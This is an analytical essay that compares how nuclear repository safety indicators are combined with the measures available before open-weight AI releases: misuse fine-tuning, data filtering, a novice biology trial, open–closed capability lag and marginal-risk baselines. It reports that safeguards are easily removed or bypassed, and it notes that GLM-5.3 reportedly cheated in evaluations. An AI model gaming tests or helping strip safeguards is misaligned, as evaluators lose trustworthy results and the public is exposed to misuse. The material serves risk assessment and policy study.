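Now let a shared error, such as a mistake in the release model, cause three quarters of the false passes. An unsafe repository then passes both indicators 15% of the time because of the shared error. When there is no shared error, it passes each indicator about 5.9% of the time, which keeps the total for each at 20%. The chance that it passes both is

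0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153

and two passes leave about 1.7%.

| Evidence | Chance that the repository is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One pass | 2.2% |
| Two passes, independent errors | 0.44% |
| Two passes, three quarters of false passes shared | 1.7% |
| Any number of passes with the same shared error | At least 1.6% |

The last row follows because the shared error alone lets 15% of unsafe repositories through, however many indicators the operator calculates.

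If the operator halved the chance of the shared error, perhaps by measuring the rock better, a repository that passed a single indicator would have a 1.4% chance of being unsafe. That is lower than any number of additional indicators could achieve. Adding a second test with unrelated errors would lower the chance to 1.1%, even if half of all unsafe repositories passed that test. Evidence about how long the containers last is closer to such a test than another indicator is, because it comes partly from experiments, though the release model usually relies on the same container lifetime.

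The ranking of the options depends on these probabilities, which nobody can measure for a real repository. If the shared error caused only a quarter of the false passes, a second indicator would leave 0.8%, while halving the shared error would leave 1.9% after one pass. An operator who wants credit for a second indicator therefore has to show how many of its possible errors are separate from those of the first.

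### Rules for combining the results

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give different rules for combining an argument's legs, depending on how they are related. They treat confidence as a personal probability that a claim is true, and apply the rules only after checking that the argument is logically sound.

- If the legs are independent, multiply the doubts. Confidence of 95% and 90% leaves a doubt of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%.
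- If one leg removes no doubts beyond those the other already removes, use the stronger leg alone.
- If the legs deal with separate concerns, weight the confidence in each by the importance of its concern and add them up.

Two legs that each remove 49% of the total doubt give 74% confidence if they are independent, 49% if they remove the same doubts, and 98% if they remove entirely different ones. The claim of independence also needs support. If assessors are only 90% sure of it, Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the first rule's 99.5% confidence to 89.5%, less than the stronger leg gave alone. When assessors do not know how the legs are related, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying the alternatives to see how much the answer changes.

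A regulator also needs a rule for turning several results into one decision. For example, a repository's dose might be 30% of its limit while its concentration and flux are both 150% of their reference values.

If every indicator must be below its reference value, this repository fails. This rule rejects more unsafe repositories, to the extent that the indicators' errors are independent, but it also rejects more safe ones. If a safe repository has a 10% chance of failing each indicator, and the failures are independent, 19% of safe repositories fail at least one of two indicators and 27% fail at least one of three. The strictest reference value also tends to decide the outcome, even if it was set low only to make a comparison more convincing, as Wolf and colleagues did.

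If the decision is based on dose and the other indicators are only supporting evidence, the repository passes. This rule is closest to the IAEA's position. Its weakness is that the other indicators can't change the decision. An operator might calculate them carefully when they agree with the dose and explain them away when they don't.

An average with equal weights gives 110%, so the repository fails again. But a repository with a dose at 200% of its limit and the other two indicators at 10% would average 73% and pass, although it breaks the only limit that directly protects people. Averaging also counts the same information twice when the flow of water cancels, since two thirds of the score then comes from one comparison. Weights make more sense for separate scenarios, such as a slow release through groundwater and an accidental drilling, which the risk formula already weights by probability.

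The IAEA also wanted readers to judge the range of indicators for themselves. A farmer beside the site and a government scientist may care about different things, and this approach accommodates both. However, three curves that all lie below their reference lines look like three separate confirmations, and most readers can't tell that they come from one calculation unless the operator says so. The approach also doesn't settle whether a regulator should grant a licence.

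The most workable licensing rule seems to be to base the decision on dose or risk, but require the operator to investigate any other indicator that exceeds its reference value and publish the reason before the decision is made. The other indicators would then have an effect without turning every comparison with natural levels into a legal limit.

### When indicators disagree

The worked example assumed that a safe repository always passes, so a single failure would prove it unsafe. Real reference values are not that reliable. If a safe repository independently fails each indicator 10% of the time, the meaning of a split result depends on how the errors are linked.

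| Errors that let an unsafe repository pass | Chance that it is unsafe after one pass and one failure |
|---|---|
| Independent | 16% |
| Three quarters shared | 5% |

The chance before any assessment was 10%, so the same split result raises concern in the first case and slightly reduces it in the second. When most errors are shared, an unsafe repository tends to pass both indicators or fail both, so a split is more typical of a safe repository that failed one indicator because its reference value was too strict. Counting passes and failures does not distinguish the two cases.

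When two indicators disagree, finding the step where their calculations differ gives the operator one specific assumption to check. If a repository fails on flux but passes on concentration, the operator has assumed more water for dilution than the flux reference implies. If it fails on concentration but passes on dose, the reference concentration may be stricter than the dose limit for the dominant radionuclide, as it was for iodine in the German salt model. If it passes on concentration but fails on dose, food chains are the likely cause.

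A disagreement of this kind can't expose a mistake in the release model, because the mistake raises or lowers all the results together. Exposing it requires evidence from outside the model that conflicts with the results. The IAEA mentions the age of groundwater as a sign of how slowly it moves, and finding young water where the model predicts old water would cast doubt on dose, concentration and flux at once. Reports that chlorine-36 from nuclear weapons tests had been found inside Yucca Mountain raised this kind of doubt, although later studies could not confirm them.

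### Choosing which results to show

An operator can calculate many indicators, compare each with several defensible reference values and publish only the most favourable results. In the worked example, two independent passes left a 0.44% chance that the repository was unsafe, but that figure holds only if the operator chose the two indicators before seeing the results. With seven independent indicators, the number of safety indicators in SPIN, an unsafe repository passes at least two 42% of the time. If the operator calculates all seven and publishes only two passes, the chance that the repository is unsafe is about 4.5%, ten times as high. If it publishes only one pass, the chance is 8%, only slightly lower than before the assessment. Shared errors weaken this effect, because indicators that tend to be wrong together give the operator fewer different results to choose from.

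Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting that the German design exceeded the Finnish release limits, even though they thought the limits unsuitable for that design. The IAEA asked for a "complete and unbiased presentation" of a range of indicators. But it also advised operators to choose indicators that suit their audiences' expectations, which an operator could use to justify leaving out an unfavourable one. A stronger safeguard is for the operator and the regulator to agree in advance on the indicators, the reference values, the area for any comparison with nature, and what will follow if the repository fails on an indicator. The operator would then publish every result, including those for any indicator it added later.

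### What an indicator can add without being independent

A second indicator can still be useful. Its defenders can argue that it only needs to remove one particular uncertainty, not test the whole repository independently. A critic who rejects the dose because nobody knows what people will eat in 50,000 years can't raise that objection to the flux.

The two-leg formula supports this reply. Suppose the release model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the further assumptions about water and habits raise the chance that some part of the dose calculation is wrong to 30%. With a equal to 0.1 as before, the dose alone gives 63% confidence, and the flux gives 81%, whether alone or combined with the dose. Adding the flux to the dose therefore raises confidence considerably, provided that comparison with nature is a sound argument for safety. The doubt about the rock remains, but the result no longer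 depends on the assumptions about water and habits.

For example, a repository might have a dose that is 1% of the limit and a flux that is 1% of the natural flux. A future diet that raised the dose a thousandfold would bring it to ten times the limit. But if natural radionuclides behave like those from the repository, that diet would also raise people's natural dose a thousandfold, and the repository would still add only about 1% to it. If the release model had instead underestimated releases by a factor of a thousand, the dose would be ten times the limit and the flux would be ten times the natural flux.

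Comparisons with nature are also unaffected by some errors in radiation science. The IAEA noted that the assumed relationship between dose and harm may not remain valid. If scientists found that every radionuclide was twice as harmful as previously thought, the radiotoxicity of the release and of the natural flux would both double, and the ratio between them would stay the same. But the harm from the repository would be twice the earlier estimate, so the operator would still have to reconsider the dose limit.

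## Partial measures available before an open-weight AI release

A developer that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, also has to judge consequences that depend on people it knows nothing about. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently. Before a release, researchers can measure how capable the model becomes when someone retrains it for misuse, how long the effects of filtering its training data last, how much AI models help untrained people, and how far open models trail closed ones, although none of these is a measure of harm.

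### Why a release cannot be undone

People use a closed model through the developer's own service, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. People can copy the files, pass them on, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), likewise concluded that nobody can recall every copy.

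Openness also has benefits. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that the developer can't change or discontinue. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

Publishing a harmful model is a more serious mistake than holding back a harmless one, because a developer can publish a model later but can't take it back. A repository operator updates its safety case before each major decision, so it has more chances to change course than a developer, whose last chance comes just before it uploads the weights.

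### What nobody can measure beforehand

A simplified formula shows what a developer would need to know:

extra harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who try to cause a particular kind of harm, p₁ is their chance of success with the model, p₀ is their chance without it, and H is the damage from one success. Tests before release give some information about p₁ and p₀. N and H depend on strangers' goals and the state of society's defences, possibly years later. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty with open-weight models, because the risk depends partly on the resources and aims of people outside the developer's control.

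Even p₁ is hard to estimate, because a capable model is only one of the things an attacker needs. For example, an attacker with a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) still has to get it to a victim.

### Capability after training for misuse

Developers of open models had often tested safety by counting how many dangerous requests the model refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argued that this tests the wrong version of the model, since attackers can retrain it. The team, at OpenAI, studied gpt-oss-120b before the company released it in August 2025. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

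The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, and then to become as good as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly compared the trained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

| Test | Result after training for misuse |
|---|---|
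| Unsafe requests | Almost no refusals |
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same as o3 on average |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Slight improvement, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints |

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss also fell short. OpenAI also considered the marginal risk small because another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

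An experiment like this can only show that an attacker could do at least this well, although the study's title refers to a worst case. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better. Their training data were limited and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their model also used simple tools, which may improve after the release while the weights stay the same. On the other hand, few attackers have OpenAI's training methods, and assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have.

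The comparison with other open models errs in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so they underestimated what the models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The remaining uncertainty comes from the tests, because some scores had confidence intervals several percentage points wide and most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

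The meaning of a score also depends on how the attacker works. By extrapolation, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional hacking exercises. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching published code for flaws on a private computer, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed in a live system.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications). The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

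The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. The original test was easy to game because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed items that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version that hid the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

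They then trained the filtered models further on biology texts. The models' scores stayed low through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Those safeguards can also wear off when someone retrains the model for a harmless purpose, but the effects of filtering lasted through that kind of retraining too.

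The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so the effect lasts at least that long. O'Brien and colleagues said that this is not much training, and that an attacker who can do 100 steps can probably do many more. They expected good data to be harder to obtain than additional training, since creating the harmless test and its texts had cost more than $200,000. If so, filtering makes misuse more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

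Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers supplied a relevant text, as a search tool might. Adding another kind of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood every attack.

It is unclear how much filtering would help a large modern model. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, has 320 billion parameters, about 46 times as many as the models in this study. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model may learn a fact just as well from half as many documents, whereas O'Brien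 and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents.

Filtering seems best suited to specialised facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has worked less well, perhaps because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. Filtering may not do much to prevent hacking either. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, the usual cause was a general weakness, such as poor time management or clumsy use of tools, and no developer would want to filter out the skills needed to overcome such weaknesses.

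### A trial with novices

Scores like these measure what a model can do but not how much it helps a person. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help people in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks.

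| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

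Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the formula above, p₁ − p₀ could then be anywhere from −0.26p₀ to 1.62p₀. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore consistent with both a slight hindrance and a large increase in risk.

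The trial shows that test scores can overstate how much a model helps novices in practice. The models had matched or beaten experts on written biology tests, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. Nobody had retrained the models for the tasks, and both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since. The result also doesn't apply to experts, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. However, success would be harder in reality, where people would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and connect the steps into one project.

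Such a trial is also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A developer that waited for an equivalent trial of its own model would delay its release by many months, so in practice developers have to rely on results for older models.

### The lag between open and closed models

Another kind of measure is how soon abilities spread from closed models to open ones. Analysts test an open model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and count the months between them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading open model on its index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

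The lag differs on other tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, trailed by four months on 70 short hacking tasks and by almost seven months on simulated attacks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier closed models' scores.

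| Analyst | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Average of the best open models | 4 months |
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
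| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from four to almost seven months. It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released in 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Barry's later figure doesn't show that it has widened again, because Epoch AI uses different tests. AISI thought its own setup slightly underestimated the open models, and gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it had few of them. Its simulated networks also had no defenders.

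If a model finds an answer without solving the problem, its score overstates its skill and its lag looks too short. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but broke the rules in other evaluations. Wallace and colleagues tried to prevent such cheating by blocking websites that contained solutions.

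AISI values the lag mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. While an ability exists only in closed models, defenders can use those models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own company, Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete exploits by itself, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than five months later, the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits, were public.

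The lag between closed and open models does not show how dangerous an ability is. If the lag stays at six months while closed models improve quickly, open models will improve just as quickly six months later. The lag also doesn't account for price. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model that performed similarly, so the open model made the same ability cheaper as well as harder to control.

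### What evaluators published about the 2026 releases

For some releases in 2026, developers or government institutes published assessments before the weights came out. In July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of that month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in cybersecurity. Outsiders can therefore at least partly assess a model before its release.

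Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai, by contrast, would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks and spent the two weeks evaluating the model's safety with selected security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

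Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring can work on Z.ai's own service, but people who run their own copies can leave them out. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and the experiment with gpt-oss showed how completely retraining can remove them. Benchmark scores for the published version don't measure what a retrained version could do.

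Much of the independent evidence came later. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. In Fasano and colleagues' own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so these results deserve some caution, though they are consistent with earlier findings about GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and the non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing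 exploits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These later assessments can warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but they came too late to affect the release of GLM-5.3.

### Evidence of misuse after release

In principle, incidents after a release could show whether the earlier measures were any good. Lambert (2026) looked for such evidence in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. More than a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, he had seen little public sign that much had changed, and he concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated. A wave of reports of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of that month he still largely held his view, but was nervous about it.

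These two observations leave N and H uncertain even after a release. More reports of flaws may mean that defenders, who also use AI to find them, are fixing software faster. When an attack happens, investigators may be unable to tell which model the attacker used, since no developer keeps records of what people do with private copies.

Controlled tests give clearer evidence of what attackers could do. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish security fixes in its code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert notes that a real attacker would still have to lure people to a website containing the exploit.

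Attackers may also have had little need for new exploits. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) wrote in September that criminals were using AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but that he had seen little evidence that they routinely used it to create exploits for unknown flaws. His best guess was that years-old flaws still earned them enough money. If he is right, the quiet first weeks after the release of GLM-5.3 reflect what was easiest for criminals at the time, and misuse could grow once defenders have fixed the old flaws.

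## Whether AI measures can be combined as repository indicators are

Retraining tests, filtering experiments, novice trials and estimates of the lag each describe part of the possible consequences of publishing a model's weights. A flux or a concentration also describes only part of a repository's safety, but engineers interpret several of these indicators together. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on why the method works for repositories.

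### Four conditions

Physics connects the repository indicators, so analysts can calculate concentration from flux and dose from concentration. The natural reference values come from rocks and rivers that the operator did not create. Analysts know which assumptions each indicator leaves out, so they can trace a disagreement between indicators to a particular step. Operators and regulators also agree that dose, or the risk calculated from it, is what ultimately matters.

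| Condition | Repository | AI release | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of calculation links the measures | Flux, concentration and dose follow from one another | No equation links test scores, people's success and harm | No |
| The reference value comes from outside the project | Natural rocks and waters | Existing tools and models, including the developer's own | Partly |
| The differences in assumptions are known | Flux leaves out dilution and diet | Capability tests leave out users; the novice trial leaves out experts and retraining | Partly |
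| There is an agreed anchor | Dose, with a legal limit | No agreed measure of harm and no limit | No |

The verdicts in the last column and the repository parallels that follow are original to this comparison. AI researchers seem to have borrowed the idea of a safety case from nuclear power, but not its safety indicators.

The most serious gap is that no chain of calculations links AI measures to harm. The formula for extra harm, N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, resembles the risk formula for repositories, but nobody can convert a benchmark score into p₁. Hong and colleagues' trial showed how far a model's test scores can differ from the help it gives novices. The measures also tend to come from different models. A developer may have a retraining test of its new model, a filtering experiment on a much smaller one and a trial that used last year's models.

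Dose, concentration and flux are easy to connect because one release model produces all three, so they also tend to be wrong together. AI measures come from separate experiments, which makes them harder to connect, but comparing them may be more likely to reveal errors.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a possible anchor for AI measures. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No current test can estimate such a probability, and they expect early safety cases to rely on proxies such as capability thresholds. This is like judging a repository by how long its canisters last before anyone has worked out how long they need to last.

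### Marginal risk as the counterpart of natural background

Developers who can't estimate the total harm can try to estimate the increase. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as the amount by which they raise the risk of deliberate misuse above that from closed models or older technologies, such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing a particular threat:

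1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all the steps. Their own analysis of two threats gave opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person.

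The first judgement dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working exploits, so the same six steps might lead to a different judgement today.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that people should use marginal risk to judge the risks of openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it more cautiously as one possible approach.

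Marginal risk has the same attraction as a comparison with natural radioactivity, because it removes quantities that nobody can predict. If the existing harm is N × p₀ × H, then

extra harm / existing harm = (p₁ − p₀) / p₀

If the release changes neither the number of attackers (N) nor the damage from each success (H), both cancel out of the ratio, much as future diets do when an analyst compares a repository's uranium with natural uranium. In principle, a trial like Hong and colleagues' can estimate this ratio directly. But a free and well-known model may raise N by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried, or raise H by making larger attacks possible.

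The comparison also needs an acceptable baseline. People have always lived with natural radioactivity, yet the IAEA still wanted operators to show that the natural level was safe. Nobody has lived for long with the risk from recent AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether models pose risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. That baseline is more like natural background radiation, because people have some experience of it and new models don't change it.

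### A baseline that rises with each release

If the baseline includes the latest models, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. If every release adds exactly 10%, each adds more risk than the one before.

| Releases | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
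| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 10% | 159% |

If each release raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, the risk after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original level, although every release passed. A repository can't produce this effect, because building it doesn't change the natural levels it is compared with. The uranium in granite is there regardless of nuclear power, and an operator who builds a second repository still has to compare it with natural water.

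A stricter limit for each release would not solve the problem. To keep the total increase to 10% after ten releases, each could add only about 1%, far too little for a trial like Hong and colleagues' to detect. The total increase from a fixed baseline is larger and therefore easier to measure.

Developers compare their models with recent ones, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already did about as well as gpt-oss on a biology test. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that justifying a release this way relies on a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, and the next developer can count those models as background too.

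*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a baseline that changes with the models on the market may lead to "risk creep", but that a fixed one could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

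*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning was that strict safeguards achieve little once a dangerous alternative exists. Williams and colleagues reply that weakening safeguards would leave misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. They add that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

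A developer that publishes just after a reckless competitor looks safer by comparison, as does a repository at a site with high natural radioactivity. But the developer can choose when to publish.

The total risk at a single moment can also be large even when each marginal risk is small. In an example adapted from *marginal risk is bs*, a forum discussion, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2%. If any one developer were absent, it would still be 96%, so each could truthfully report a marginal risk of only about 3 percentage points.

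With a fixed baseline, however, a developer whose model added nothing would fail the test after ten releases by other companies, because of what those companies had published. It would help to report both the increase over existing models and the increase over the fixed baseline, just as Becker and colleagues wanted operators to use both a local and a general reference value. The first figure shows what withholding this release would achieve, and the second shows whether the total has become too high. If it has, no single developer can bring it down by withholding one more model, and governments and defenders have to act as well.

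### Decay, improvement and adaptation

Radioactive waste becomes less hazardous as it decays, but a published model can become more capable as people find better ways to use it, even though its weights don't change. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements after release can raise a model's capability well beyond what its safety tests showed. Cheaper computing and better software for running the model as an agent also increase what it can do.

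The danger a released model adds can also fall over time, as defenders repair the flaws it can exploit and attackers move on to newer models. But this decline doesn't follow a known half-life, and part of it occurs only because the newer models have raised the baseline of what attackers can already do.

Schröder and Rosca-Bocancea could multiply the fractions that pass each barrier because the same radionuclides have to cross the barriers in turn. AI safeguards don't form a sequence like this. People who misuse a model also adapt to its safeguards, which groundwater doesn't do. For example, an attacker who finds that filtering has removed a model's knowledge of biology can give it the missing documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their tests.

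One attacker's success can also help all the others. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI and Z.ai developed together, distinguishes four kinds of actor, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download. Evidence that novices can't remove the safeguards is therefore of little use unless skilled teams can't either.

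### How AI safety cases combine arguments

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system can be trusted to behave well, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it.

Publishing the weights rules out control, which requires the weights to stay secure, and undermines trust, because strangers can retrain the model. An AI adviser would have to judge the same evidence as a human one. That leaves inability, which Clymer and colleagues define for a system without any restrictions, as if its developer had published it. The argument depends on five claims:

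- The harmless test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones.
- The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do.
- The model will remain incapable when people modify it later.
- The testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

All five have to be true. For claims of this kind, Clymer and colleagues use the rule

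P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has a chance of only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

For two arguments that would each be enough alone, the rule is

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

Suppose argument B has an 80% chance of being sound. If argument A is sound 80% of the time when B fails, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. If A is sound only 20% of the time when B fails, that chance is 84%. The rule can therefore account for shared errors, but only if the developer can say how often both arguments fail together. Clymer and colleagues let the developer decide whether to assign probabilities at all.

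Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case includes a buffer for a year of better prompting and software, and for substantial further training. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. That works for a closed model because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. An open model's buffer would have to last as long as anyone might use the model.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks, using Bloomfield and Rushby's method of multiplying the confidence in each component. This part has seven components and supports the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. With illustrative probabilities, they calculated a confidence of 20%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3%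 confidence in each component, which they thought extremely difficult to achieve.

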